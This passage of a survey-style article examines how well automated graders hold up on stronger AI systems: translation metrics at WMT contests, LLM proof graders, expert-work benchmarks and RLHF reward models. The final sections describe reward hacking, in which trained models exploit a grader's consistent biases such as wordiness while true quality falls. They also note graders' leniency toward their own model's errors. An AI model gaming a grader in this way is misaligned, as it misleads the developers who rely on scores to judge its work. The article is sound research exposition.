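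A more capable grader is not necessarily stricter. *CyclicJudge* (2026) found that Gemini 3 Flash, the strongest model in its comparison by consensus, was the most lenient grader on MT-Bench and one of the harshest on another benchmark. Qwen 2.5 7B, the weakest, gave low marks to the three strongest models and high marks to itself. The graders disagreed, but the study had no correct scores with which to determine which of them were wrong.

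## Translation metrics, checked every year as systems improved

Singh and colleagues compared only two generations of models, but machine translation has a much longer record. *Tangled up in BLEU* (Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn, 2020) describes an annual contest for programs that score translations, which the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) has run since 2007. Each year, teams enter new translation systems, people rate a sample of the translations, and the organizers compare the programs' scores with those ratings. Several old programs stay in the contest as baselines, so it tests the same graders on new systems every year.

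Translation researchers call these graders "metrics". Most compare a translation with a reference, which is a human translator's version of the same text.

| Metric | How it scores a translation |
|---|---|
| BLEU (2002) | Counts runs of words that also appear in the reference |
| chrF (2015) | Does the same with runs of characters |
| YiSi-1 (2019) | Compares meaning with the reference, using a language model's numerical representations of words |
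| COMET-22 (2022) | Predicts a human rating, using a neural network trained on past ratings |
| GPT-4.1 as grader | Gives a score in answer to a prompt, without seeing the reference |

BLEU has hardly changed since 2002, but its correlation with human ratings of translations between English and German changed every year from 2006 to 2016. The correlation was low in most years up to 2012. Mathur and colleagues suggest this was because some strong systems then used hand-written rules, and BLEU tends to give such systems low scores. Neural networks later replaced them, and most metrics correlate well with human ratings of neural systems. BLEU therefore seemed to become more accurate over that period as translation improved, probably because the newer systems worked differently.

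### The best systems of 2019

Ma, Wei and colleagues (2019), in *Results of the WMT19 Metrics Shared Task*, tested metrics on 233 systems in 18 language pairs. They averaged the human ratings of each system's translations and calculated the Pearson correlation between these averages and each metric's scores. A correlation of 1 means the metric's scores rise in a straight line as the human ratings rise, 0 means there is no linear relationship, and −1 means the scores fall in a straight line as the ratings rise.

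Ma and colleagues then repeated the calculation, dropping the worst systems each time until only the top four were left. In seven of the 18 language pairs, the correlations fell towards zero or below. For translation from English into German, BLEU's correlation was 0.969 with all 22 systems, below 0.5 with the top ten, and negative with the top six or four. They concluded that BLEU was no longer reliable for judging the best systems, provided their human ratings were sound.

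That looks like a grader becoming less accurate outside the range it was calibrated on, but not every language pair followed the pattern. Correlations for English–Chinese rose as the weaker systems dropped out. Mathur and colleagues looked at the four language pairs in which the best systems came close to human quality, where any decline should have been sharpest. Correlations fell in two, stayed level in one and rose in the other. They also fell in English–Kazakh, where even the best systems were far from human quality.

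In the 2019 analysis, the number of systems also shrank as their average quality rose. To separate these effects, Mathur and colleagues held the number fixed at four or eight, starting with the worst systems and moving up the ranking one place at a time. The metrics' correlation with human scores showed no consistent trend as quality rose. With only four systems, the results were extremely unstable. In German–English, BLEU correlated perfectly with the human scores for the systems ranked second to fifth, but its correlation was −1 for the top four, even though the two groups shared three systems.

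This does not mean that metrics stay reliable on strong systems. Mathur and colleagues think the typical 10 to 15 systems per language pair are too few to tell.

### Range restriction

A correlation can also fall because the systems are close in quality, even if the metric is just as accurate as before. Statisticians call this range restriction. Suppose a metric's score is the system's true quality plus a random error, and let k be the spread (standard deviation) of true quality divided by the spread of the errors. The correlation is then

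r = k / √(1 + k²)

If the systems vary widely, k is large and r is close to 1. If they are nearly equal, k is small and most of the variation in scores comes from the errors.

Two of the 22 English–German systems were much worse than the rest. BLEU's correlation was 0.97 with them and 0.81 without them, which correspond to k values of 4.0 and 1.4 in the formula. Range restriction would therefore explain the whole drop if removing the two systems cut the spread in quality to about a third of its original size.

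The other metrics scored the same systems, so the same cut should apply to them. The last column below gives the correlation the formula then predicts. ESIM is another trained neural metric, and YiSi-2 is a version of YiSi-1 that compares the translation with the source text instead of a reference.

| Metric | All 22 systems | Without the two worst | Predicted from the narrower range |
|---|---|---|---|
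| BLEU | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.81 (used to set the cut) |
| chrF | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.86 |
| ESIM | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| YiSi-1 | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| YiSi-2 | 0.92 | −0.01 | 0.63 |

The prediction works well for chrF, ESIM and YiSi-1, so their lower correlations are not evidence that they were less accurate on the better systems. It fails for YiSi-2, which had a correlation of 0.92 only because it gave the worst system a low score. Its scores for the other systems were unrelated to their quality. The prediction also fails for a second implementation of BLEU, which processes the text differently and whose correlation fell from 0.92 to 0.42.

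An outlier can also hide how accurate a metric is on the other systems. In Gujarati–English, most metrics scored one poor system too highly, and removing it raised BLEU's correlation from 0.83 to 0.97. Mathur and colleagues recommend removing outliers before calculating a correlation, but they warn against reporting only the result without outliers, since misjudging a very bad system is a real error.

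The same applies to graders of chatbots. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with people more often when the two models it was comparing were further apart in quality.

Even if range restriction explains the metric's apparent decline, the metric is still no more useful for comparing similar systems, which is what most researchers want to do. Mathur and colleagues examined all 1,362 pairs of systems from 2019. In more than half of the pairs where BLEU showed a statistically significant lead of up to three points, human ratings showed no significant difference. The same was true of about a quarter of the pairs with leads of three to five points. Checking with another metric would often not have helped, because over half of each metric's wrong decisions were also made by the other four metrics they studied.

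### Near-perfect translations

Individual translations provide far more data than whole systems. *Can Automatic Metrics Assess High-Quality Translations?* (Agrawal, Farinhas and colleagues, 2024) uses ratings in which trained linguists marked every error. A minor error subtracts one point and a major error five, so a perfect translation scores zero. Perfect translations have become common, making up between 19% and 63% of each dataset in the paper.

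The study measured how well metrics ranked different translations of the same text, first using all translations and then only those without a major error. The table gives rank correlations for English–German, with equal sample sizes in both columns. GEMBA-MQM is a prompt that asks GPT-4 to list a translation's errors.

| Metric | All translations | No major errors |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.303 | 0.146 |
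| chrF | 0.267 | 0.136 |
| COMET | 0.461 | 0.202 |
| GEMBA-MQM | 0.462 | 0.368 |

All four correlations fell. Agrawal and colleagues suggest range restriction as a possible cause, since translations without a major error have similar scores and are often tied. That probably isn't the whole explanation, because COMET and GEMBA-MQM did equally well on the full set of translations, so a narrower range alone should have affected them about equally. Instead, COMET's correlation fell by more than half and GEMBA-MQM's by only a fifth. GEMBA-MQM may have an advantage because it counts errors, as the linguists did, and can therefore give two translations the same score.

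Agrawal and colleagues also ran a test that doesn't depend on correlation, checking whether metrics gave perfect translations a score of at least 0.99 out of 1. Nine of the 15 metrics fell short of that score. This matters to anyone who uses the score to judge a single translation. It is weaker evidence that the metrics can't recognize perfect translations, because a metric that never goes above 0.9 could still score perfect translations higher than flawed ones.

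GEMBA-MQM was the best at identifying perfect translations, but it often found no errors in GPT-4's own translations when the linguists had found some. The models in *Verification Mirage* were similarly lenient towards their own errors.

### Translations by language models in 2024

By 2024, general-purpose language models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 were among the best translators. Freitag, Mathur and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLMs Breaking MT Metrics?*, tested whether existing metrics could still judge these models' translations. They found no problems with metrics trained on human ratings.

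They used a statistic called soft pairwise accuracy to measure how well each metric compares systems. For each pair of systems, a significance test on the human ratings gives a p-value, which here indicates how certain it is that one system is better. The same test on the metric's scores gives a second p-value. The metric's accuracy on that pair is one minus the difference between the two, and its overall accuracy is the average over all pairs. A metric therefore does well if its scores show about the same certainty as the human ratings. A perfect metric scores 1, and one that can't tell systems apart scores about 0.5.

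COMET-22 scored clearly higher than chrF, which counts matching characters, in all three language pairs: 0.879 against 0.750 for English–German, 0.778 against 0.581 for English–Spanish, and 0.813 against 0.767 for Japanese–Chinese. It did so even though it was trained on human ratings collected mainly at the 2017 to 2019 contests, before any of these language models existed.

A separate part of the contest tested metrics on more than 100 linguistic phenomena, such as particular verb tenses. The metrics were more accurate at detecting errors in language models' translations than in those of older neural systems. Zhou and colleagues, by contrast, found that graders miss more of a stronger model's errors, though the task and the graders were very different.

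Freitag and colleagues also mention a study of biomedical texts in which trained metrics appeared to have overfitted to the subjects the contest normally covers. A metric can therefore do well on new systems every year without being tested on other kinds of text.

### The reversal in 2025

A year later, chrF was more accurate than COMET-22. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman et al., 2025) reports average soft pairwise accuracies of 0.709 for COMET-22, 0.789 for chrF and 0.849 for GPT-4.1 across the 14 language pairs that had references.

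One likely cause was that some teams had tuned their translation systems to score well on automatic metrics, which can raise a system's score without producing translations that people prefer. Lavie and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis using only systems very unlikely to have been tuned this way, mostly general-purpose language models and public translation services. The table gives both results and the averages over the three language pairs of 2024. CometKiwi is related to COMET-22 but works without a reference translation.

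| Metric | Trained on human ratings? | 2024 | 2025, all systems | 2025, without systems likely tuned to metrics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMET-22 | Yes | 0.823 | 0.709 | 0.770 |
| CometKiwi | Yes | 0.734 | 0.526 | 0.551 |
| chrF | No | 0.699 | 0.789 | 0.786 |
| BLEU | No | 0.663 | 0.770 | 0.769 |
| YiSi-1 | No | 0.734 | 0.791 | 0.789 |
| GPT-4.1 | No | | 0.849 | 0.840 |

Without the tuned systems, COMET-22 rose to 0.770 and its deficit against chrF shrank from 0.080 to 0.016. The scores of chrF, BLEU and YiSi-1 hardly moved, as expected, since few developers now tune against them. Tuning therefore seems to account for most of COMET-22's deficit in 2025, but it doesn't explain why COMET-22 lost the large lead it had in 2024. CometKiwi still scored close to the level of a metric that doesn't distinguish between systems.

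The biggest gain in the smaller set, from 0.572 to 0.684, was for a deliberately limited baseline that scores the translation without the source text or a reference. Perhaps the tuned systems had learned to produce text that trained metrics rate as fluent, whether or not it matched the source.

The way the organizers chose systems for human rating may have made matters worse. They could not afford to have people rate every entry, so they usually picked 18 systems per language pair, largely by automatic scores (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2025, *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems*). For most pairs, those scores combined ratings from GPT-4.1 and another language model with three trained metrics, two of them from the COMET family. This selection favored systems tuned to these metrics over untuned systems that the metrics underrated.

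Lavie and colleagues give several other possible reasons for the change from earlier years:

- The organizers had deliberately chosen source texts that were hard to translate.
- The segments were longer, often whole paragraphs, so there were fewer of them to score in each language pair.
- The contest covered more languages, and the quality of the translations varied more.

They ruled out the choice of statistic as the cause. With an older statistic that doesn't account for how certain each comparison is, COMET-22 scored 0.701, chrF 0.783 and GPT-4.1 0.849.

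GPT-4.1's success was also limited to comparing whole systems. At ranking different translations of the same segment, chrF scored 0.554, COMET-22 0.539 and GPT-4.1 only 0.489. Claude 4 scored 0.833 on systems but 0.352 on segments. Errors on single translations can average out over a whole test set, so a grader that ranks models well may still mark individual answers poorly.

Some of the 2025 systems also made a mistake that was new to the contest, translating into the wrong language, dialect or script, such as writing Serbian in Latin letters when the task called for Cyrillic. Lavie and colleagues tested how well metrics could identify catastrophic translations, those a human rater had scored below 10 out of 100. They used the F1 score, which is high only if a metric catches most of the bad translations and raises few false alarms. For Serbian, a second human rater scored 86%, GPT-4.1 74%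 and COMET-22 42%. A grader can thus fail on new systems because their errors are unfamiliar, even when those errors are obvious to a person.

### Comparing one year with the next

Changes in the contest can evidently move a metric's score by almost as much as COMET-22's fell between 2024 and 2025. The score of chrF, a simpler metric, rose by 0.09 between the two contests, even though nobody changed chrF and it has no training data to go out of date. COMET-22's decline therefore can't be read as a measure of how fast a trained grader becomes outdated.

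Comparing metrics within each year reduces this problem, because they all score the same translations. Both trained metrics in the table fell while all three simple ones rose. This could be because the trained metrics were ageing or because the languages changed. Only Japanese–Chinese was in the main results in both years, and Lavie and colleagues note that trained metrics do worse on kinds of text missing from their training data.

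The conditions may have favored the simple metrics in other ways. In 2025, people rated only the half of the source texts on which the systems' translations differed most, as measured by chrF. Reference quality matters too. In three language pairs, raters placed the human reference below several machine translations, and chrF scored 0.15 lower there than in the pairs with the best references.

The human rating method also changed, but this is a less likely explanation. The main results in 2024 used detailed error marking, while most of the 2025 ratings came from a quicker method in which raters highlight errors and then give an overall score. Freitag and colleagues had tried the quicker method on nine language pairs in 2024, and most metrics kept a similar rank.

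The contest's current statistics also can't detect every way a metric might become less accurate as systems improve. Since 2024, they have measured only how well metrics rank systems and translations. If a metric began scoring every new system ten points too high, its result would stay the same, though the error would mislead only people who rely on the absolute scores.

Human raters can serve as a baseline for comparing metrics across years and subjects. *Has Machine Translation Evaluation Achieved Human Parity?* (2025) added human raters to the metric rankings from several past contests, so that each metric's agreement with the official ratings could be compared with another person's. Schmidt, Wahle and colleagues (2026), in *Who Watches the Watchmen?*, recommend the same comparison when testing metrics on new subjects. On texts about chemistry, which the metrics had not seen in training,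 the metrics' agreement with human raters was 0.78 to 0.83, while the raters' agreement with one another was 0.96.

The contest changed again in 2026. In March, *WMT26 General MT shared task* (Kocmi, 2026) announced that people would rate every system, not just those selected by automatic metrics, and that the organizers were preparing a new rating method based on contrasting translations. WMT (2026) scheduled the conference for late October. Rating every system removes one source of bias, but the new method makes the 2026 results harder to compare with those of 2025.

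The organizers could separate ageing from these other changes by keeping a few old translation systems in the contest. Each year, the old systems would translate the new texts, and the same people would rate translations from the old and new systems together. If a metric remained accurate on the old systems but not on the new ones, the texts, languages and raters could not explain the difference. Developers who grade chatbots could do the same by including answers from an older model whenever they collect new expert labels.

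## Graders of expert work in current benchmarks

The translation contest tests old metrics on new systems every year. Graders in benchmarks of expert work, such as proofs or medical advice, are more often validated only once, on outputs from the models available at the time. How far that validation can be trusted for later models depends on whose outputs it covered and on how closely the grader agrees with experts compared with how closely experts agree with one another.

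### ProofAutoGrader

Google DeepMind built ProofAutoGrader to mark proofs at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (Luong, Hwang et al., 2025) describes the grader as Gemini 2.5 Pro with a prompt containing the problem, a reference solution, marking guidelines and the proof to mark. It gives one of four scores: 7 for a correct proof, 6 for an almost correct one, 1 for partial progress and 0 for anything less.

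To validate the grader, experts marked 840 solutions, one from each of 14 models to each of 60 problems. The grader's average score for each model correlated with the experts' average at 0.96 on the 30 basic problems and 0.93 on the 30 advanced ones. Google DeepMind also had expert marks for 170 internal systems from its preparation for the 2025 IMO. For those systems, the correlation on advanced problems was 0.87.

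As with translation metrics, correlations between averages can hide mistakes on single outputs and any error that raises every score equally. Luong and colleagues report that the grader generally tends to score too high. Its most common mistake, judged against the experts' marks, was confusing incorrect proofs with partial ones, which usually changes the score by only a point. More seriously, it sometimes marked down correct proofs that took an unusual route and sometimes missed basic errors of logic. In one of the problem cases they list, a solution shows that A is at least as large as both B and C, then wrongly concludes that B is at least as large as C.

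The validation included few good proofs of hard problems. Experts gave the models only about 17% of the available points on the advanced set, and more than a quarter of those points went to one system, the version of Gemini Deep Think that reached gold-medal standard at the IMO. A model that solves most olympiad problems would give the grader mainly complete proofs, and its few wrong ones would probably be harder to spot. Luong and colleagues used expert marks for all their main proof results, but they offer the grader to other researchers for assessing future models.

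Grading short answers is easier. Their grader for this task, AnswerAutoGrader, is also built on Gemini 2.5 Pro. It extracts the final answer and checks whether it is equivalent to the one in the key. The table compares its grades with those of human graders on 800 solutions by Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3.

| | Correct (humans) | Wrong (humans) |
|---|---|---|
| Grader passes | 517 | 1 |
| Grader fails | 8 | 274 |

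The grader has a sensitivity of 98.5%, a specificity of 99.6% and a J of 0.98. There is less reason to worry about its accuracy on stronger models, because it checks only the final answer, and a stronger model's final answer looks much like a weaker one's. Because it ignores the reasoning, it also passes lucky guesses.

### Why the correlation was lower on internal systems

The fall from 0.93 to 0.87 could be due to chance alone rather than the grader losing accuracy on stronger models. With only 14 models, a correlation of 0.93 has a 95% interval of roughly 0.79 to 0.98.

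Range restriction could also explain the lower correlation. By the formula used for translation metrics, the correlation would fall to 0.87 if the internal systems' true scores were spread about 30% less widely than the public models' scores. That is plausible because much of the public models' spread comes from one system. The standard deviation of their advanced scores is 17 points with the gold-medal system and 10.5 without it. The scores of systems that one company developed for one contest may well vary even less.

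The pool also differed in origin, since all 170 systems came from the company that made the grader. If they were mostly versions of Gemini, the grader may have been lenient towards them. This could lower the correlation if the leniency varied from system to system, but not if it was equal for all of them.

So the 0.87 is weak evidence of a decline, although it doesn't rule one out. Google DeepMind already has the experts' average and the grader's for each internal system, so it could check whether the gap between them grows as the systems get better.

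### Marking single proofs

Luong and colleagues also released 1,000 expert-marked solutions to the advanced problems, with roughly equal numbers of correct, almost correct, partial and incorrect proofs. Without a reference solution or guidelines, Gemini 2.5 Pro put only 44% of them in the right category, compared with about 25% expected from guessing.

Reference solutions help, but marking guidelines may help more. Mahdavi, Mahdavinia and colleagues (2025) tested this in *REFGRADER* by using Gemini 2.5 Pro to grade two sets of proofs. The first contained 90 solutions to IMO shortlist problems, all written by Gemini 2.5 Pro itself. The second came from MathArena, a project in which human judges mark models' answers to recent contests. It began as 385 solutions by 12 models, and the researchers removed most of those that had scored zero.

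Their full method first groups known solutions by approach and finds the group closest to the proof being marked. It then breaks the matching solution into its main steps, divides the seven points among them, and marks the proof against those steps. One version awards points for "milestones", which are intermediate results that the proof establishes by any route. The table gives weighted kappa and, in brackets, the average error in points out of seven.

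| Method | MathArena | IMO shortlist |
|---|---|---|
| Single prompt, no reference | 0.36 (2.32) | 0.43 (1.76) |
| Matching reference solution | 0.42 (2.27) | 0.55 (1.58) |
| Reference and marking scheme | 0.67 (1.49) | 0.70 (1.26) |
| Reference and milestone scheme | 0.73 (1.26) | 0.71 (1.20) |

On MathArena, nearly all the improvement came from the marking scheme. The single prompt did badly because it scored weak proofs too high, almost never giving less than 3 points. It came within one point of the human mark 32% of the time, while a grader that always gave the most common mark would have done so 56% of the time. Its scores still correlated with the human marks at 0.66, which is a good reason to distrust validations that report only a correlation.

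Even the single-prompt grader separated complete proofs from incomplete ones fairly well. If stronger models mostly write complete proofs, its tendency to score weak proofs too high will matter less, and its average error could fall even if it gets no better at finding subtle mistakes. Mahdavi and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro already made fewer naive errors, such as "proving" a general claim by checking a few examples, than the models they had studied earlier.

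The full method also has a weakness with stronger models. Its reference solutions come from an online forum for contest mathematics, so it can match a proof only to approaches that people have posted there. This rarely matters in human contests because, according to Luong and colleagues, few solutions fall completely outside the marking scheme. Solutions from stronger models may do so more often.

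### Newer graders on planted errors

In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (October 2026), Ospanov, Feng and colleagues tested more recent models as graders. They planted errors in reference solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, with each error meant to lose a certain number of points. Two experts independently marked the resulting 48 solutions. They gave the same mark 58% of the time and were within a point of each other 85% of the time, with a weighted kappa of 0.76.

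None of the 14 models in the main comparison matched that. Even with the reference solution and marking scheme, all stayed below 0.70, a threshold that education researchers have proposed for automated scoring. Without those aids, the best reached 0.53. A few smaller models, including GPT-5-mini, did better without the aids, apparently because they could not follow the reference solution and made things up.

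The study also ran ProofAutoGrader's prompt on four newer models, taking the most common mark from 16 attempts. The last column shows a method that Ospanov and colleagues propose. The model writes an argument for each possible mark from 0 to 7, then repeatedly rates how fair the arguments are, rating the ones that look best most often.

| Grading model | Kappa, ProofAutoGrader's prompt | Average over- or undermarking (points) | Kappa, proposed method |
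|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.55 | −1.06 | 0.66 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.44 | +1.49 | 0.63 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.38 | +1.93 | 0.57 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.26 | +2.34 | 0.35 |

These figures are far from 0.93, but they are based on marks for single proofs, while 0.93 is based on averages for whole models. The original prompt also allows only scores of 0, 1, 6 and 7, so if the researchers used it unchanged, the grader could not have matched an expert's 3 or 4. The poor result is still a warning to anyone planning to keep the prompt and update the model, because with the same prompt one model marked proofs a point too low and another marked them more than two points too high.

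This study varies the grader but not the model being graded. Its proofs are human solutions with deliberate flaws, so it can't show how graders handle the mistakes a strong model makes naturally. The researchers also had Claude Opus 4.6 plant errors in solutions to the same problems, and the graders' kappa was on average 0.07 higher on these than on the errors people had planted. A developer who validates a grader on machine-made errors may therefore overestimate its accuracy.

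### Medical advice, professional tasks and research

Outside mathematics, there is often no single reference solution, so developers ask experts to write a checklist for each task. *HealthBench* (Arora, Wei and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's test of medical conversations, uses criteria written by 262 physicians, and GPT-4.1 judges whether a response meets each one. When OpenAI compared these judgments with physicians' own, GPT-4.1's F1 score, averaged over "met" and "not met", was 0.71, and it did better than the average physician in five of the seven themes. A checklist turns one hard judgment into many easier ones, as splitting a proof into steps does. But it can miss whatever the experts did not foresee, and a stronger model may make mistakes that no criterion covers.

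*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) covers professional tasks from 44 occupations, and its graders compare two pieces of finished work. The automated grader agreed with human experts 66% of the time, while the experts agreed with one another 71% of the time. That gap is small, but Dorner and colleagues showed that agreement alone doesn't guarantee the right ranking of models. Experts' differences of taste tend to cancel out over many tasks, but a grader biased toward one model's style will favor that model on every task. GDPval's headline results come from human experts, and the automated grader is a cheaper substitute.

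In *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), AI agents try to replicate 20 machine-learning papers, and a grader marks their code and results against detailed checklists. The grader, OpenAI's o3-mini, had an F1 score of 0.83 against expert marks. The validation set was partial replications of five papers, either created from scratch or adapted from the original authors' code, so it may have contained little work like what agents submit. A similar mismatch mattered in *BenGER*, whose grader of German legal reasoning passed its test on human-written solutions but failed on those written by language models.

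All three validations date from 2025 and so can't include outputs from any model released in 2026.

### Proposals for AI safety research

Research proposals are even harder to grade, because there is no reference solution, no detailed checklist, and no quick way to learn which proposal would have worked. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) tested whether models can tell which of two AI safety proposals experienced researchers would prefer.

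Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, and ten researchers with six months to four years of experience scored them from 1 to 5. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The final benchmark has 92 pairs of proposals. For each pair, one researcher was strongly confident about both proposals and scored them at least two points apart, so these should be the clearer cases. Baig and colleagues estimate that other researchers would agree with the label 77% of the time.

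The best of 19 models, Claude Fable 5, agreed with 60% of the labels, and the worst with about 41%. Guessing on 92 pairs would usually give a score between 40% and 60%, so only Fable 5 did better than chance, and only narrowly. Even that is uncertain, because the 92 pairs draw on 50 proposals, some of which appear in as many as ten pairs, so a model that misjudges one of those proposals can get several pairs wrong.

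A grader with 60% agreement would be almost useless in practice. If it errs at the same rate on correct and incorrect answers, its J is 0.20, and by Dorner and colleagues' formula it would save at most 4% of the expert labels.

Baig and colleagues found two weaknesses that help explain the low scores. Swapping the order of the two proposals changed a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points, and models whose probabilities changed more tended to score lower. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, even though their instructions included the human rubric, with its guidance to researchers not to focus on this. Hiding the question raised accuracy by 17 points on pairs of proposals that shared one, though there were only 18 such pairs.

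Baig and colleagues tested models released between late 2025 and the summer of 2026. Apart from Fable 5, the judgments of newer models such as Claude Opus 5 were as hard to distinguish from guessing as those of older ones such as Claude Opus 4.5. The test gives no clear sign that newer models in general judge proposals better, though it is small enough that it could miss a modest improvement.

### Whether newer graders are better graders

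These benchmarks give little support to the idea that developers can deal with stronger models by always using the latest model as the grader. On the 1,000 expert-marked proofs, the gold-medal version of Gemini Deep Think put 50% in the right category and o3 put 54%, although Deep Think had earned 66% of the points for writing advanced proofs and o3 only 21%. Deep Think's mistakes were slightly smaller on average, so the two were about equally good at marking.

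The contrast is sharper in research. *TasteVal* (2026) measures how efficiently models choose experiments on open-ended AI research tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best attempt by a human expert, and the models' efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025. In that test a model sees each experiment's result before choosing the next, whereas in *TASTE* it has to predict what people will think of a plan that nobody has carried out. Getting better at choosing experiments evidently doesn't guarantee getting better at predicting those opinions.

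Longer reasoning raised Fable 5's score on *TASTE* from 48% to 60%, and it also helped when the model scored proposals one at a time. No other model improved in both formats. Some newer models may therefore judge better when they reason for longer, and the marking schemes in *REFGRADER* show that better instructions can greatly improve a given model's grading. But a developer can't infer either gain from a model's release date or from how well it solves problems. A new grader needs its own validation, ideally including the labelled outputs used for the old one, so that the two can be compared directly.

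## Graders used as training targets

Developers use graders to train models as well as to test them. The model writes several answers to a question, the grader scores them, and training makes the model more likely to write answers like the high-scoring ones. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the grader is usually a reward model trained on people's choices between pairs of answers.

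Training a model against a grader moves the model's outputs outside the range on which the grader was calibrated. An answer can score high because it is good or because the grader overrates it, and training reinforces both kinds. After enough training, overrated answers can be much more common than they were in the validation set.

### How selection favors error

Suppose a grader's score is the answer's true quality plus an error. Quality and error are independent and normally distributed, each with a standard deviation of 10 points. The errors average zero, so a validation on randomly chosen answers would show no bias.

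A developer now collects 16 answers and keeps the one the grader scores highest. On average, its score is 25 points above the mean. Quality and grader error vary equally, so half of that gain is real: the answer is 12.5 points better than average, and the grader overrates it by 12.5 points.

The general rule appears in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, by Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022):

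real share of the gain = Var(quality) / [Var(quality) + Var(error)]

| Standard deviation of quality | Standard deviation of error | Gain in score, best of 16 | Real gain | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 19.7 | 15.8 | 3.9 |
| 10 | 10 | 25.0 | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| 5 | 10 | 19.7 | 3.9 | 15.8 |

The last row is the most worrying for strong models. If nearly all of a model's answers are good, their quality varies little, so most of the gain in score from selection comes from grader error, even if the grader is as accurate as before.

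Whether a model can learn to exploit a grader's error depends on the error's source. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) splits a grader's score into true quality, bias and noise. If the error is noise that changes each time the grader marks the same answer, marking it again would remove the error on average, and the model can't learn to produce it. But if the error is bias, where the grader consistently overrates some trait such as wordiness, the model can learn that trait and show it in every later answer.

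### Failure on unfamiliar outputs

Selection error occurs even when the grader was validated on the same kinds of answers it now scores. Under the assumptions above, this error makes progress look faster than it is, but true quality still rises with the score, so a fall in quality while the score rises must have another cause.

Training against a grader may produce outputs unlike any in the validation set. In an example from Gao and colleagues, longer answers are always better in the data used to train a reward model, so it learns to give them higher scores. Training another model against it then pushes answers past the length where adding more helps, but the score keeps rising.

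Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) observed such a fall with human raters in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*. They trained models to summarize Reddit posts, using a reward model based on people's choices between summaries. To test how far they could optimize against the reward model, they trained a series of models on an early version of it, allowing each to drift further from the starting model than the last. Light training produced summaries that people liked better. With more training, people liked the summaries less than the reward model predicted, and eventually its scores were negatively correlated with human preferences.

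Human ratings were too expensive for measuring this in detail, so Gao and colleagues used a large "gold" reward model instead and treated its scores as the truth. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used most of these to train smaller reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized against each smaller model and tracked the gold model's score.

They measured how far the outputs had moved by d, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. For picking the best of n answers, the gain in gold score followed

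gain = d(α − βd)

and for reinforcement learning it followed

gain = d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β depend on the reward model. In the best-of-n formula, true quality peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues fitted this formula with n up to 1,000, then checked that it held for n up to 60,000. They attribute the β term mostly to the reward model failing on unfamiliar outputs, and β shrank as the reward model got larger.

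More training data for the reward model also helped, though a model trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons was hardly better than guessing. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) examines how far developers can safely optimize against a reward model, given the number of comparisons it was trained on.

### Keeping a reward model up to date

The usual remedy is to collect new human preferences on the latest model's outputs and retrain the reward model. Gao and colleagues worked out what this should achieve if developers cover the same total distance in k equal rounds, with a new reward model for each. Assuming that α and β stay the same and the distances add up, the gain becomes

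gain = d(α − β log d + β log k)

Refreshing the reward model therefore adds βd log k to true quality by reducing failures on unfamiliar outputs. It does not reduce selection error, which affects only α. Reducing that error requires a more accurate reward model.

By 2023, Meta was routinely updating its reward models with new data. Its report *Llama 2* (2023) describes weekly batches of human comparisons, more than a million in total, and five successive versions of the chat model. It warns that a reward model's accuracy "can quickly degrade" without data from the newest chat model, but gives no figure for the loss. The developers also scored each version with a second reward model trained on public data. The two reward models' scores had not diverged, and the developers suggest that the regular updates may be the reason.

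Meta has since published figures for a different product. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of a model that plays characters in social chat apps. The table shows how often each reward model picked the answer that annotators preferred. Guessing would give 50%.

| Reward model trained on data up to | September 2024 batch | October batch | November batch | December batch |
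|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | 72.5% | 57.2% | 55.8% | 57.5% |
| October | 71.5% | 72.1% | 55.7% | 55.5% |
| November | 73.2% | 74.3% | 72.5% | 61.9% |
| December | 74.2% | 73.5% | 75.4% | 74.2% |

A second kind of data came from annotators' live chats with the characters. On this data, the September reward model scored 60.8% on its own batch and 50.0% to 51.3% on the later ones.

These drops are much larger than the one to six points that Singh and colleagues found when they moved graders from weak models' answers to strong ones. But a reward model does better on batches it trained on, whichever model wrote the answers, and the users' prompts and the product also changed between batches. The September reward model lost about 15 points within a month and then hardly changed, which looks more like a difference between data it had and hadn't trained on than a steady decline as the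 chat model improved. Retraining fixed the drop, and the newer reward models did as well on old batches as the old ones had.

Nie and colleagues also describe a failed release. On user conversations, the reward model scored version 12 above its predecessor 70.7% of the time, compared with a typical 50% to 65% for successful versions. On internal conversations, the figure was only 43.7%. In a week-long test with real users, engagement depth fell by 2.9%. The team then capped the reward model's win rate at 65%, and the next three versions did better. One failure is weak evidence for that exact number, but it shows that an unusually large gain in score can be a bad sign.

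### Choosing a reward model by its accuracy

Developers often choose reward models by their accuracy on a fixed benchmark, but it can poorly predict how well they work in training. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among the best reward models, scores on the original RewardBench had become negatively correlated with the quality of the models trained with them. According to *West-of-N* (2024), one reason is that training needs a reward model that is accurate on the current model's highest-scoring answers, and accuracy on other models' answers doesn't always reflect that.

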